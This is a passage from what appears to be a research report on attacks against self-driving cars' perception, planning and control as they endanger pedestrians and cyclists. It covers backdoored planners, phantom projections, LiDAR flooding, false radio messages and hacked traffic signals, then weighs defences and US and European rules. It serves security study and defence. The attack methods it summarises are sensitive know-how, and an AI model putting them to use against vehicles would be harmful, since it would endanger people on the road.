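An attacker would therefore need another way to choose a trigger that looks normal. But a defender loses the same standard for judging what is normal. People stop, turn back, run and wait in odd places, so a strange movement in the training data is weaker evidence of tampering than a strange gap in a queue. This difference makes the published method harder to copy but doesn't protect a controller by itself.

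A stronger objection is that Wang and colleagues didn't include an independent emergency brake, and a working one might well have prevented the collision. The crash on the ring came about a second after the trigger. At the ring's speed of about 14 km/h, a car with the half-second delay and braking used earlier can stop completely in about 1.2 seconds, and it needs less time to slow to the speed of a moving car ahead.

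The brake's value around people depends on what the attacker has corrupted. If the backdoor is only in the planner and the brake has its own correct data, the brake can overrule the planner. If both use the same false position, neither will stop the car. At 50 km/h, a brake that waits until TTC has fallen to 1 second can reduce the impact speed but can't prevent a collision. A brake that checks only the path straight ahead also doesn't protect a cyclist alongside if the backdoor makes the car turn suddenly. The overall argument is therefore plausible for learned planners without an independent safeguard, but much weaker for a car that has one.

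### The nearest demonstrations

Searches have found no published demonstration of a backdoor in a controller that avoids pedestrians or cyclists. This could be partly because researchers have focused on other parts of the car. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) found only one attack on prediction and planning and none on learned controllers, while most attacks targeted object detection and tracking. The paper takes this as a sign that detection is the most vulnerable part of the car, but it may only be the most studied.

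*Compromising Embodied Agents with Contextual Backdoor Attacks* (2024) reports the closest case, an attack on a real vehicle built on a commercial automated-driving platform. Without the trigger, the vehicle stopped in front of boxes every time. With the trigger in view, it could drive into them, and its recordings showed that it had recognised the trigger in 8 of 10 attacked runs. This shows that a backdoor can keep a real vehicle from stopping for an obstacle. But the experiment didn't test most of what makes avoiding people difficult, such as tracking their movement, predicting their intentions and reacting when they step out from behind a van.

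*When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) describes a backdoor attack on the learned navigation of a small wheeled robot that uses a camera and LiDAR. Fixed triggers often failed because the attacker could alter what the camera recorded but not the robot's other readings. The researchers had to vary the triggers and concentrate the poisoned training data on moments when the robot's decision mattered most. A car approaching a crosswalk also combines several kinds of sensor data, so an attacker would probably face the same difficulty, plus that of a moving pedestrian.

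## False pedestrians, false cyclists and misused caution

Software that stops a car for people can also stop it when nobody is in danger, either because it detects a pedestrian who isn't there or because it reacts to a real one standing safely on the pavement. Engineers call this a false positive. It usually causes only a delay, but a sudden stop can injure someone behind the car. Designers who try to prevent needless stops may also make the car more likely to miss a real person.

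### One threshold, two kinds of error

Designers must decide how much evidence of a person should make the car brake. Suppose a detector scores everything ahead of the car on this evidence. People score 4 on average, and harmless things such as posters and shadows average 0. Both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the car brakes for anything that scores above a threshold. An attacker can lower each person's score by 1 or raise each harmless thing's score by 1.

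| Threshold | People missed, per 1,000 | Same, under attack | Needless stops, per 1,000 harmless things | Same, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 159 | 500 | 1 | 23 |
| 2 | 23 | 159 | 23 | 159 |
| 1 | 1 | 23 | 159 | 500 |

A low threshold protects people well, even when an attacker tries to hide them, but it makes phantoms much easier to create. Real scores don't follow such neat curves, but lowering the threshold also defeated most of the event-camera attack described earlier.

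The best threshold depends on what each error costs. If p is the probability that a person is in the car's path, braking is the better choice when

p·C_miss > (1 − p)·C_stop

where C_miss is the cost of not braking for a real person and C_stop the cost of a needless stop. If designers consider the first 10,000 times as bad as the second, the car should brake whenever p exceeds about 1 in 10,000. An attacker then needs to create only a slight doubt. The software can wait for more frames before it brakes, but at 50 km/h every tenth of a second of waiting uses up 1.4 metres of road.

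### Phantom images

In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues tested two commercial driver-assistance systems, one from Tesla and one from Mobileye, with images that appeared for a fraction of a second. A stop sign inserted into an advertisement on a digital billboard made a Tesla stop in the middle of the road. A Tesla slowed from about 29 to 23 km/h in response to the projected pedestrian described above. An earlier version of the paper, from 2020, reports that phantoms could also make a car steer into the oncoming lane, which is more dangerous than stopping because the car could hit a cyclist or an oncoming vehicle.

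If a projector showed a pedestrian on the road, a LiDAR would detect no body there. But a car that ignored everyone detected only by its camera would also ignore real people whom the LiDAR missed because they returned few laser points. Autoware's fusion rule had this weakness in the removal tests by Cao and colleagues.

### Harmless objects that freeze a planner

A car can also stop needlessly for objects that its sensors have detected correctly. In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) looked for such cases in the planning software of Apollo and Autoware. They wrote rules for the planner, for example that an object entirely off the road shouldn't stop a car in its lane. A program then added simulated objects to recorded drives and searched for arrangements that made the planner break a rule. The planner received each object's true position and type, so detection errors couldn't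 explain the results.

They found nine flaws. Seven could hold the car in place permanently, one could keep it from ever making a necessary lane change, and one could cause an emergency stop. Three of the nine involved people or bicycles:

- At a junction with traffic lights, Apollo stopped for a pedestrian who was standing off the road.
- At the same kind of junction, it braked hard for a pedestrian who was already leaving.
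- At a four-way stop, it waited for parked bicycles. Apollo lists the vehicles and bicycles that arrived before it and lets them go first. The planner put the parked bicycles on this list, and since they never left, the car never moved.

Another flaw came from the safety margin that the planner adds around roadside objects. If w is the width of the lane, b the margin that extends into it from each side and c the width of the car, the planner treats the lane as blocked when

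w − 2b < c

An autonomous car can get stuck in a narrow lane even when the lane is empty. In simulation, a car running Autoware stopped for two cardboard boxes beside the road and was still there half an hour later. The researchers also drove a real car past two objects in a car park and ran Autoware on the recorded data. The planner output a stop decision in every frame. The flaw therefore also occurs with real sensor data, but because a human was driving, the test doesn't show a real car getting stuck.

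Wan and colleagues attribute eight of the nine flaws to excessive caution and one to a probable programming bug. They warn that smaller margins might make the car less safe. Their rule treats the standing pedestrian as having no intention of crossing, but someone waiting for a gap in traffic looks much the same. A planner that ignored everyone standing at the kerb would not protect those about to step out.

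The tests covered only open-source planners, in versions that are now several years old. Wan and colleagues cite a video as possible evidence from a commercial car. It shows a Waymo vehicle stuck near traffic cones for more than ten minutes, although its display showed the surroundings correctly. Other drivers had to use the oncoming lane to get past. The researchers suspect the planner, but the cause was never officially reported.

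### Two pedestrians and one pattern

The stop-sign pattern that Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues put on simulated pedestrians' shirts combines both problems, because real people make the car detect a false sign. One person wearing the whole pattern never stopped the car. Two people each wearing half sometimes did, but only when they walked along with the car. The halves looked like one larger pattern from the car's camera, and walking with the car kept the pattern in view for longer.

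The comparison runs make this result less impressive:

| What the two walking pedestrians wore | Full stops in 10 runs |
|---|---|
| Both halves of the pattern | 5 |
| One half only | 3 or 2, depending on the half |
| The ordinary picture that disguised the pattern | 3 |
| Plain shirts | 1 |

With only ten runs per condition, the difference between five stops and three could easily be due to chance, and even the difference between five and one isn't statistically significant. The paper's significance tests compare how often the driving model's output mentioned signs and pedestrians, not how often the car stopped. The ordinary picture also produced a higher ratio of stop signs to pedestrians than the optimised pattern did. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that two people walking in coordination can confuse this model than that the optimised pattern causes the confusion.

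The choice of model and place also matters. The researchers tried 27 driving models and used the only one that reliably obeyed stop signs. They staged the attack at a junction where they had removed a real stop sign, and the model sometimes falsely detected a sign there even without pedestrians.

The direct harm in these runs was delay. The model's output also mentioned the two walkers less often when they wore the pattern, about 1.6 times per run compared with 4.6 in plain shirts. This is a danger because a car that mistakes people for a sign may stop for the sign and then drive on without detecting the people.

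### Stepping in front of a car that will yield

A pedestrian can stop a cautious car by stepping into its path, without using a pattern to deceive it. The car's data and its decision to brake are both correct, so better detection wouldn't prevent this.

*Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) compares crossing the road to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Pedestrians usually give way to human drivers, even when they have right of way, because a driver may be drunk or distracted. They have less reason to give way to a car that always stops. For example, suppose a pedestrian would save 10 seconds by stepping out instead of waiting, but would give up a million seconds to avoid a collision. Stepping out is then worthwhile only if the chance that the car fails to stop is below 1 in 100,000. She might come to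 be that sure that a robotaxi will stop, though she can't be with a human driver.

Cyclists have the same incentive, and Millard-Ball expects them to ride more confidently in the middle of the lane. *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) reaches a similar conclusion with a formal model. In the model, a cyclist always goes before an automated vehicle but yields to a human driver about 94% of the time. These figures depend on the values that the model assumes for each outcome.

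Millard-Ball sees a possible benefit in this as well as a problem. Cities could fence pedestrians in and punish jaywalking to keep cars moving, or accept slower cars and create streets that suit people on foot.

Millard-Ball acknowledges that the argument also depends on the car having enough distance to brake. In the earlier example, someone who steps out less than 23 metres ahead of a car doing 50 km/h gets hit however cautious the software is. The pedestrian also relies on the car to detect them. If pedestrians become used to cars that always yield, they may look less carefully, and an attack that hides them from the car would become more dangerous.

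*Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) proposes that cars shouldn't always yield. In its model, the car and the pedestrian approach the crossing point in steps, choosing at each step to go fast or slow. Slowing down loses time, but the outcome is far worse for both if they reach that point together. The chance that each has yielded rises as they get closer but never reaches 100%. The small chance that the car won't yield gives the pedestrian a reason to let it pass.

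They tested this with 27 volunteers, who each crossed 20 times in front of a real automated vehicle. For safety, the vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 metres per second, the volunteers had to take very small steps, and an operator on board could cut the power. In 57% of the recorded moments of conflict, the pedestrian eventually went first. The volunteers' behaviour fitted the model best if they saw a collision as only as bad as losing 3 seconds. Soni and Fox expect this value to be far higher in real traffic, and suggest that the volunteers trusted the operator to intervene or were reacting to the discomfort of a near miss.

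The operator had to make three emergency stops. The people involved said that they had deliberately tested the operator and would have been less aggressive without that safeguard. Three incidents are few, but they fit the claim that people take more risks when they trust a vehicle to stop.

The experiment provides little evidence about whether the proposal would be safe at normal speeds. A threat deters only people who notice it, and a small child or someone looking the other way may not. Soni and Fox suggest that the car could threaten to come uncomfortably close instead of to collide. But a car designed to pass close to people has less room for error if an attack or an ordinary fault shifts its estimate of where they are.

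### Radio messages about people

Cars can also receive reports of people by radio. A pedestrian's phone or a device on a bicycle can broadcast its position, speed and heading several times a second. The European standards body ETSI calls this broadcast a vulnerable road user awareness message, and the American equivalent is the personal safety message. A car or roadside unit can send a collective perception message, which lists the people and vehicles that the sender's sensors have detected. Either type of message could warn a driver about someone hidden behind a van.

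Cities are still testing such systems. In *Want to test a crosswalk safety app?* (2026), the City of Bellevue invited Seattle-area drivers to take part in an October test of a smartphone app that alerts them when pedestrians are entering crosswalks. Messages could also help a car check what its camera detects, although *Phantom of the ADAS* argues that vehicle radio would reduce the opportunities for phantom attacks but not eliminate them.

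The danger of a false message depends on its content. A message reporting a pedestrian who doesn't exist makes cars slow down unnecessarily, and many such messages could block a street. An altered message about a real cyclist is more dangerous, because if it overstates her speed, a car may wrongly predict that she will clear its lane in time. If an attacker suppresses her message, the car must rely on its own sensors. This is no worse than having no radio, unless the designers let the car drive faster when it receives no warnings. That design would also endanger everyone who doesn't carry a transmitter.

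Few experiments have tested false messages about pedestrians or cyclists. Li, Liu and Yang (2025), in *Conceptualizing and Modeling Communication-Based Cyberattacks on Automated Vehicles*, list false data, invented identities and blocked communication as threats to messages between vehicles and pedestrians, but they simulated only cars following one another. Gaber, Wahid and colleagues (2026), in *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions*, simulated 76 kinds of attack on radio messages, all of which falsified or suppressed messages from vehicles.

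Their simulation had 1,870 vehicles, of which 374 were attackers and 150 adjusted their speed in response to messages. Without an attack there were 66 collisions. False reports of speed and similar motion data raised the total to 105. In one collision, a stationary car reported travelling at 166 km/h, and the car behind accelerated into it at about 24 km/h. Attacks that falsified positions or suppressed messages produced 74 collisions, and some other attacks produced fewer than 66. Each case ran only once, so small differences could be due to chance.

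The results also exaggerate the danger to a car with working sensors. Gaber and colleagues switched off the simulator's normal check for a safe following speed while a vehicle was acting on messages. They also disabled message security, although they point out that message security wouldn't solve the problem. A digital signature proves who sent a message and that nobody altered it, but an authorised sender can still lie. In a pedestrian warning system, anyone with an approved phone could send false messages.

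### Traffic lights and crosswalk buttons

Some traffic lights respond to reports from road users. In the Netherlands, cyclists could run an app that reported their approach to the signal controller so that their light turned green sooner. Zolder's *Hacking the traffic light of the future* describes how researchers at a Dutch security company made two such systems respond to cyclists who didn't exist. Neither system verified that a report came from a real cyclist, and neither could reliably distinguish one cyclist from another.

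One of the systems served traffic lights in about ten municipalities. A fake cyclist shortened the wait for a green bicycle light, or turned the light green at once if there was no other traffic. The controller's safeguards still prevented conflicting green lights, so Zolder compares the effect to somebody pressing the button all the time. According to DutchNews.nl's *Ethical hackers do not give green light to smart traffic app* (2020), more than a hundred traffic lights may have had the flaw. The partnership behind the apps took them offline for improvement, and said the apps couldn't have caused a dangerous combination of green lights.

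The attack therefore mainly caused delay, including for real pedestrians and cyclists waiting to cross the other way. Zolder adds that annoyed road users are dangerous, which is plausible, but the demonstration didn't measure this. Cars can cause similar delays. Trend Micro's *Single Connected Car Can Trick Smart Traffic Lights Into Causing Intersection Clogging* describes a University of Michigan study in which false data from one vehicle misled a signal controller about how congested the junction was.

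In April 2025, someone tampered with crosswalk buttons in Palo Alto, Menlo Park and Redwood City, California, so that they played fake messages in the voices of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Within days, buttons in Seattle were playing imitations of Jeff Bezos, as Language Log's *Crosswalk protest art* (2025) recorded. Hernandez, in *Crosswalk signals were hacked because of a weak password*, reported that California's transport department, Caltrans, had never changed the manufacturer's default passwords.

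The crosswalk hack was a prank, but blind pedestrians use the sound to know when to cross. Gizmodo's *Crosswalks in Silicon Valley Hacked to Talk Like Musk and Zuckerberg* described some danger to them, although the usual alerts still played before the fake voices. The response may have affected them more, because the crossings gave them less help while the systems were off. All three Californian authorities disabled the systems before restoring them, according to the Mountain View Voice. An attacker who replaced the alerts themselves could tell someone to walk into moving traffic.

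### Who a needless stop hurts

A sudden stop is most dangerous for whoever is close behind. If a cyclist is following the car and both are travelling at speed v, the gap she needs to avoid hitting it is

gap = v·t + v²/(2a_b) − v²/(2a_c)

where t is her reaction time, a_b the deceleration of the bicycle and a_c that of the car. At 25 km/h, with a one-second reaction and decelerations of 4 and 6 m/s², she needs about 9 metres. If she is only 5 metres behind, she hits the stopped car at about 20 km/h. The driver of a following car might have automatic emergency braking to help, but she doesn't.

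A car that stays stopped creates other risks. Cyclists have to move into traffic to pass it, and drivers may cross into the oncoming lane, as they did around the Waymo vehicle. If the car has stopped at a crosswalk, a pedestrian may think it is letting her cross, but it hides her from drivers in the next lane. Wan and colleagues also point out that a stuck car can delay emergency services.

False alarms can also hurt people by leading developers to accept slower reactions to real people in order to reduce needless braking. In March 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing its classification of her. When it finally predicted an imminent collision, it delayed braking for one second. Uber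 had programmed the delay because the system was prone to false alarms, and removed it after the crash. Nobody had attacked the car, and the Board gave the probable cause as the safety driver's failure to watch the road.

An attacker who repeatedly created phantoms could put developers under the same pressure. In the threshold example, raising the threshold from 1 to 3 would nearly eliminate needless stops but increase the number of people missed from 1 to 159 per 1,000. This risk is plausible, but there is no public record of a company making its cars less cautious because of such attacks.

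A car could slow gently when the evidence of a pedestrian is weak and brake hard only when it becomes strong. Slowing to 30 km/h would cut the stopping distance in the earlier example from 23 metres to 10. Gentle slowing would delay the car by a few seconds if the pedestrian turned out to be a phantom, and it would give a cyclist behind the car more time to react than hard braking would. Wan and colleagues suggest safety margins that shrink as the car slows, so that it could creep past a harmless object instead of waiting indefinitely.

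## Defences, safety tests and rules

Most defences check sensor data for signs that they are false, such as an echo with the wrong timing or a gap in the point cloud. Others make the software harder to fool, limit how strongly a controller can react, or slow the car so that errors do less harm. Researchers have tested few of these defences with a person as the target, and none of the studies below shows a defence preventing a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist.

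### LiDARs that recognise their own pulses

Newer LiDARs use randomised pulse timing and pulse fingerprinting, which make false echoes harder to produce. *Navigating Threats* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2024) compares nine sensors. None of the three first-generation models randomises its timing, but five of the six newer ones do.

Sato and colleagues found that two commercial sensors with fingerprinting send a pair of pulses for each measurement and vary the interval between them. The sensor apparently accepts an echo only if the interval between its pulses matches. Manufacturers added both features to stop LiDARs on neighbouring cars from interfering with one another, not for security.

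Fingerprinting makes a flooding attack on LiDAR more difficult and expensive but doesn't stop it. The flooding attack that hides almost everything from an ordinary LiDAR removed at most about 20% of the points from two fingerprinted sensors, but it got past a third because that sensor's fingerprint was too simple. Sato and colleagues then adapted the attack using some knowledge of how the sensors scan, and it removed 96% to 100% of the points in the targeted area on the two better sensors.

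On one of those sensors, the adapted attack weakened as the area grew, and tripling the width cut the share of points removed from 96% to 38%. That limit gives pedestrians little protection, because a pedestrian takes up less than 1° of the view at 40 metres. In the road test with a real person, the attack still raised the miss rate by 40 percentage points at 30 to 40 metres.

Fingerprinting requires more laser power but does not cause more false alarms. A more complex fingerprint needs more pulses, and doubling the number of pulses doubles the power, which may harm people's eyes. If the manufacturer halves the energy of each pulse to keep the power the same, the range falls by about 30%, because the echo from a surface that fills the beam weakens with the square of the distance. People in dark clothes would be among the first to drop out of range because they already return weak echoes.

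Sato and colleagues also point out that flooding leaves a distinctive random scatter of points, which software should be able to recognise. They didn't test this. Rain and snow scatter points too, so they could cause many false alarms.

### Gaps and shadows

A solid object blocks the lidar's laser and leaves an empty region, called a shadow, behind it in the point cloud. If there is a shadow but the detector reports no object, something may be hidden. *Using 3D Shadows to Detect Object Hiding Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2022) proposes using shadows as a second way to find objects when an attack has displaced or disguised their points. The hidden objects it describes are vehicles.

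Cao and colleagues designed a similar check against their own removal attack. It measures empty space that isn't the shadow of a detected object and raises an alarm above about 15 cubic metres, a threshold they chose from tests on vehicles. As a rough calculation, suppose the LiDAR is 2 metres above the road, the hidden object is 10 metres away and the check measures the shadow over the next 10 metres. The rear of a car, 1.8 by 1.5 metres, leaves a shadow of about 33 cubic metres. An adult, 0.5 by 1.7 metres, leaves about 12, so the check would catch the car but miss the person. A lower threshold would catch both, but it would also flag the shadows of bins and other street furniture that the detector hadn't listed.

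Cao and colleagues considered shadow checks too slow for real-time use and proposed a simpler check that looks for directions in which the LiDAR recorded no points. It flags any gap wider than 1°, the narrowest they thought an attacker could produce. The size of the hidden object matters less here, because the attack determines the width of the gap. However, the check works only against attacks that leave the gap empty. Flooding fills it with scattered points, and a mirror with points from the road.

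*Shadow-Catcher* (Hau, Demetriou and colleagues, 2020) uses shadows to detect ghost objects that an attacker has injected. A real pedestrian casts a shadow of a certain shape, which a ghost usually lacks. The researchers developed the method because earlier defences were impractical or covered only vehicles, although pedestrians and cyclists are easier to fake. Few defences have been shown to work for vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists alike, but this one identified anomalous shadows with more than 94% accuracy for all three on the KITTI recordings.

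Such a check can endanger a real pedestrian by dismissing them as a ghost. The nuScenes recordings average 27 labelled vehicles and pedestrians per frame. At ten sweeps a second, a check that wrongly rejected 1% of them would make almost three mistakes a second. Requiring three rejections in a row would reduce that to about one an hour if the errors were independent, but real errors tend to cluster. The three sweeps would also take 0.3 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 4 metres.

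### Small objects and short times

A check tuned to cars can miss pedestrians because they are smaller and may be in view for less time. Suppose the check raises an alarm when at least five of the last ten sweeps look suspicious. Suppose also that a hidden car makes a sweep look suspicious half of the time, while a hidden pedestrian, who would have returned a third as many points, does so only a fifth of the time. Over ten sweeps, which take one second, the check has a 62% chance of catching the car and a 3% chance of catching the pedestrian. The check also gets many more chances to catch a vehicle ahead, which tends to stay in view for much longer, whereas a child who runs out from behind a van may be in view for little more than a second.

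Designers could require only two suspicious sweeps, which would raise the chance of detecting the pedestrian to 62%. But if harmless scenes look suspicious in 5% of sweeps, false alarms would rise from fewer than one in 10,000 ten-sweep periods to about one in 12. These figures are illustrative, but any check that gathers evidence over time faces the same trade-off.

### Comparing sensors and tracking motion

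An attack on one sensor leaves the others working, so software can compare their results. The benefit depends on what the car does when they disagree. Suppose a camera and a LiDAR each miss 10% of people and each falsely detect someone in 1% of empty scenes, and their errors are independent:

| The car brakes if | People missed | False detections | People missed when an attack blinds the LiDAR |
|---|---|---|---|
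| Both sensors detect a person | 19% | 0.01% | 100% |
| Either sensor detects a person | 1% | 2% | 10% |

Requiring both sensors to detect a person before braking nearly eliminates false alarms, but it lets an attacker hide someone by fooling either one. Autoware used such a rule in the removal tests. Braking when either sensor detects a person protects people much better but produces 200 times as many false detections. Slowing gently when only one sensor detects a person would make those false detections less disruptive.

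Sato and colleagues say that fusion with cameras and radar could help mitigate attacks but is "far from being sufficient as a defense", partly because researchers have found weaknesses in those sensors too. Radar is also least helpful for detecting people, because they return weak echoes.

Software can also check whether objects move plausibly. A pedestrian in the middle of an open road can't vanish between two sweeps, so the car could keep tracking her and slow down until another sensor confirms that the road is clear. This works only if the car detected her before the attack began. In the 60 km/h road test, the attack had already hidden the person at 70 metres, where the measurements started, so the car may never have tracked that person.

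Tracking can also help an attacker. In the rules Zhang and colleagues use to trace errors through a car, a tracker can turn an intermittent false detection into a continuous one by filling the gaps. A tracker that kept a pedestrian for longer after detection failed would also keep a phantom for longer.

### Training against patches

In adversarial training, developers create altered images that fool the model, label them correctly and add them to its training data. Guesmi and Shafique list this among the most widely studied defences for image models. Other methods make random changes to each image before the detector receives it, or simplify the image to remove fine patterns. Simplifying the image could make it harder to detect distant pedestrians, who may be only 14 pixels wide.

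Training on known attacks doesn't guarantee resistance to new ones, and it can make a detector worse on ordinary images. Suppose it reduces the share of people missed under attack from 80% to 40%, but raises the share missed otherwise from 5% to 6%. If a fraction q of encounters involves an attack, the training prevents more misses than it causes only when

40·q > 1·(1 − q)

which means that q must exceed 1 in 41. No attack on a car's perception is publicly known to have injured a pedestrian or cyclist, so the real fraction is far lower. A detector with this trade-off would endanger more people than it protected. The same test applies to every defence that makes ordinary detection worse. It is also a good reason to prefer defences that improve both, such as more training data on children and cyclists.

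### Authenticated links and messages

A camera can attach a code to each part of an image, calculated from the data and a secret key shared with the car's computer. If interference removes rows or an intruder alters pixels on the way to the computer, the code no longer matches. Unlike most of these defences, authentication works equally well whatever the image contains, so a small or distant person gets the same protection as a lorry.

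The code detects damage to a frame but doesn't repair it. A car that discards every damaged frame has no usable camera images for as long as the interference lasts, so it still needs a safe response. Ordinary electrical noise could also cause mismatches. The code can't detect a printed pattern, because the camera records the pattern accurately, or changes that malware makes to the image after the computer has checked it.

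Digital signatures do the same for radio messages, although an approved sender can still lie. A car can limit the harm by letting messages make it more cautious but never less. A false message could then make the car slow down, but not make it ignore someone its own sensors had detected.

### Limiting what a controller can amplify

Burbano and colleagues proposed two defences against backdoors in the controllers that keep a car's distance and lane position. Their attack makes a controller overreact to inputs that oscillate at one frequency, so they measured the most that each controller amplifies an input at any frequency. This report converts their decibel figures to plain factors.

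The simpler defence is regularisation, which penalises large values when engineers tune a controller on recorded data:

minimise (error on the recorded drives) + λ·(size of the tuned values)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

| Backdoored controller | Amplification without regularisation | With regularisation |
|---|---|---|
| Distance, PID | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Distance, LQR | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Lane, PID | 2.5 | 1.5 |
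| Lane, LQR | 1.9 | 1.0 |

Regularisation helped three of the four controllers but not the LQR distance controller, which had the largest amplification. In LQR tuning, the penalty applies to intermediate values, so later steps can still produce a controller that overreacts to one rhythm. These are the best results across a wide range of penalty strengths (λ). An extreme penalty on a PID controller reduces its three settings to zero, which removes the backdoor but also stops the controller from responding to anything.

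The second defence, robust optimisation, assumes the recorded data may have been altered. It looks for the LQR controller that performs best on those data while keeping amplification below a limit γ for every alteration up to a size ε. There are infinitely many such alterations, but Burbano and colleagues proved that a single condition covers them all, so a computer can solve the problem. They report that in several simulations with this defence, the attacker couldn't cause a crash.

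The guarantee holds only if the attacker has altered no data point by more than ε, and the designer has to choose ε without knowing what the attacker did. It is also a guarantee about a simplified model of the car. Neither defence raises alarms, so the possible drawback is a less responsive controller.

Burbano and colleagues tested only car following and lane keeping. The lane-keeping result is more relevant to people outside the car, because a car that doesn't overreact is less likely to stray into a cycle lane. But limiting amplification doesn't make the car stop for a pedestrian. Burbano and colleagues also advise developers to check where their tuning data come from, which would help against backdoors in any part of the car.

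### Slowing down

A slower car needs less distance to stop, whatever caused the late detection. The table shows the speed at which a car hits someone in its path if it first detects them at the given distance, with the half-second delay and braking of 6 m/s² used throughout:

| Car's speed | Detected at 20 m | Detected at 10 m | Detected at 5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 22 km/h | 45 km/h | 50 km/h |
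| 40 km/h | Stops | 30 km/h | 40 km/h |
| 30 km/h | Stops | Stops | 28 km/h |
| 20 km/h | Stops | Stops | 7 km/h |

Slowing from 50 to 30 km/h helps even if the car never detects the person. By Hussain and colleagues' estimates, the pedestrian's risk of death falls from nearly 30% to about 5%.

Sato and colleagues recommend that companies develop ways to check whether sensors are working and to respond safely when they aren't. They describe the right response as an open problem that depends heavily on the situation. They suggest slowing down as a simple option, since human drivers get the same advice when they are uncertain, but they didn't test it. Slowing suddenly on a fast road could cause a rear-end collision.

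A car that slows only after an alarm must detect that something is wrong, though it doesn't have to identify the attack. This defence fails when an attack produces plausible data, as the mirror did. Driving more slowly wherever people are likely to step out, such as near crosswalks, schools and rows of parked cars, works without an alarm. It also protects people from ordinary detection errors, which are much more common than attacks.

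Permanently reducing speed from 50 km/h to 30 km/h adds 48 seconds per kilometre, raising the driving time from 72 seconds to 120. Slowing for 200 metres after a false alarm adds about 10 seconds. An attacker could trigger false alarms to hold up traffic, but a car that slows is a much smaller problem than one that stops. For city streets, lower speed is the best-supported defence of those covered here, because its benefit follows from physics and doesn't depend on assumptions about the attacker.

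### The US rule on emergency braking

In 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued FMVSS 127, a standard that requires automatic emergency braking on new cars and light trucks. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* estimates that the standard would save at least 362 lives and prevent or reduce 24,321 injuries a year, at an annual cost of $354 million. It notes that 77% of pedestrian deaths happen in the dark.

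The rule's text, in eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, requires the brakes to respond to pedestrians at speeds between 10 and 73 km/h. In the track tests, the car must not touch the dummy at all:

| Situation | Dummy | Car's speed | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosses from the right | Adult at 5 km/h | 10–60 km/h | Day and dark |
| Crosses from the left | Adult at 8 km/h | 10–60 km/h | Day |
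| Comes out from behind parked vehicles | Child at 5 km/h | 10–50 km/h | Day |
| Stands in the car's path | Adult | 10–55 km/h | Day and dark |
| Walks ahead in the same direction | Adult at 5 km/h | 10–65 km/h | Day and dark |

The child test leaves little time for security checks. Based on the dimensions in the rule, the child comes into view about 2.3 metres from the middle of the car's path, or 1.7 seconds before impact. With the delay and braking assumed above, a car at 50 km/h can stop in time only if the child comes into view at least 1.66 seconds before impact. If the car brakes at 9 m/s², which is realistic on the dry test surface, it needs only about 1.3 seconds. Even then, the car would fail the test if a security check delayed braking by another half-second.

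Two more tests check for needless braking. The car drives at 80 km/h over a steel plate in one test and between two parked vehicles in the other, and it must not brake sharply in either. Neither test uses a poster, a projected image or anything else that resembles a person.

The automatic emergency braking rule does not include tests with a cyclist dummy. Streetsblog USA's *Four Things to Know About the Historic Automatic Emergency Braking Rule* (2024) pointed out that the rule doesn't specifically include people on bicycles or scooters or in wheelchairs, despite many comments from advocates. NHTSA said it wanted to explore additional test dummies.

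FMVSS 127, the US rule requiring automatic emergency braking, isn't yet in force for new cars, and its deadline may move. Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026), in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, report that a carmakers' association challenged the rule in court in January 2025. The court put the case on hold the next month, and it was still on hold in April 2026. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the deadline for most manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031. The proposal isn't final, so the 2029 deadline still stands. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* explains that preliminary tests of 2025 models found problems at high speed and in low light. NHTSA also asks for data on false braking.

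Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, reports that the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called the delay unnecessary. The group found it confusing that the government would delay the technology while speeding up the deployment of autonomous vehicles, which rely on automatic braking.

No test in the rule involves an attack. Testers must keep the sensors free of obstructions, and they don't test in rain or fog or while the car's malfunction light is on. The requirement closest to covering an attack is that the system must continuously detect malfunctions, including poor performance caused by a blocked sensor, and notify the driver. NHTSA's November proposal would add a procedure to check that the system does this. A jammed LiDAR might count as a malfunction, but the rule requires only a notification, which is of little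 use in a robotaxi with nobody in the driver's seat.

### European ratings and UN rules

Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars in Europe, has tested braking for cyclists as well as pedestrians since 2018. Its *AEB VRU Test Protocol* (2019) defines each pedestrian scenario by where the dummy would hit the front of the car if the car didn't brake. For example, an adult dummy might be hit a quarter or three-quarters of the way across the front, and a child dummy in the middle. The rating scheme Euro NCAP introduced in 2026 varies the test conditions more. Unlike the US rule, these tests reward cars that brake for cyclists, but they don't include a deliberate attack on the sensors.

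UN Regulation 155 requires a manufacturer to have a system for managing cyber risks, to assess the risks to each type of vehicle and to test its security measures before approval. It has applied to all new cars in the European Union since July 2024. The threats it lists include false messages to the vehicle. But the manufacturer largely decides what to test, and the regulation doesn't require a test scenario with a pedestrian or a cyclist. The United States doesn't apply UN vehicle regulations, and NHTSA's cybersecurity guidance is voluntary.

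Many manufacturers follow the standard ISO/SAE 21434 to meet these requirements. Engineers list the ways an attack could cause damage, rate how severe the damage would be and how feasible the attack is, and combine the two ratings into a measure of risk. The standard's definition of a road user includes pedestrians and cyclists, so an injury to someone outside the car counts as damage, which makes the standard better in this respect than most of the attack studies. However, it sets out a process without requiring a level of performance, so a company can follow it without ever driving a car towards a dummy in a test.

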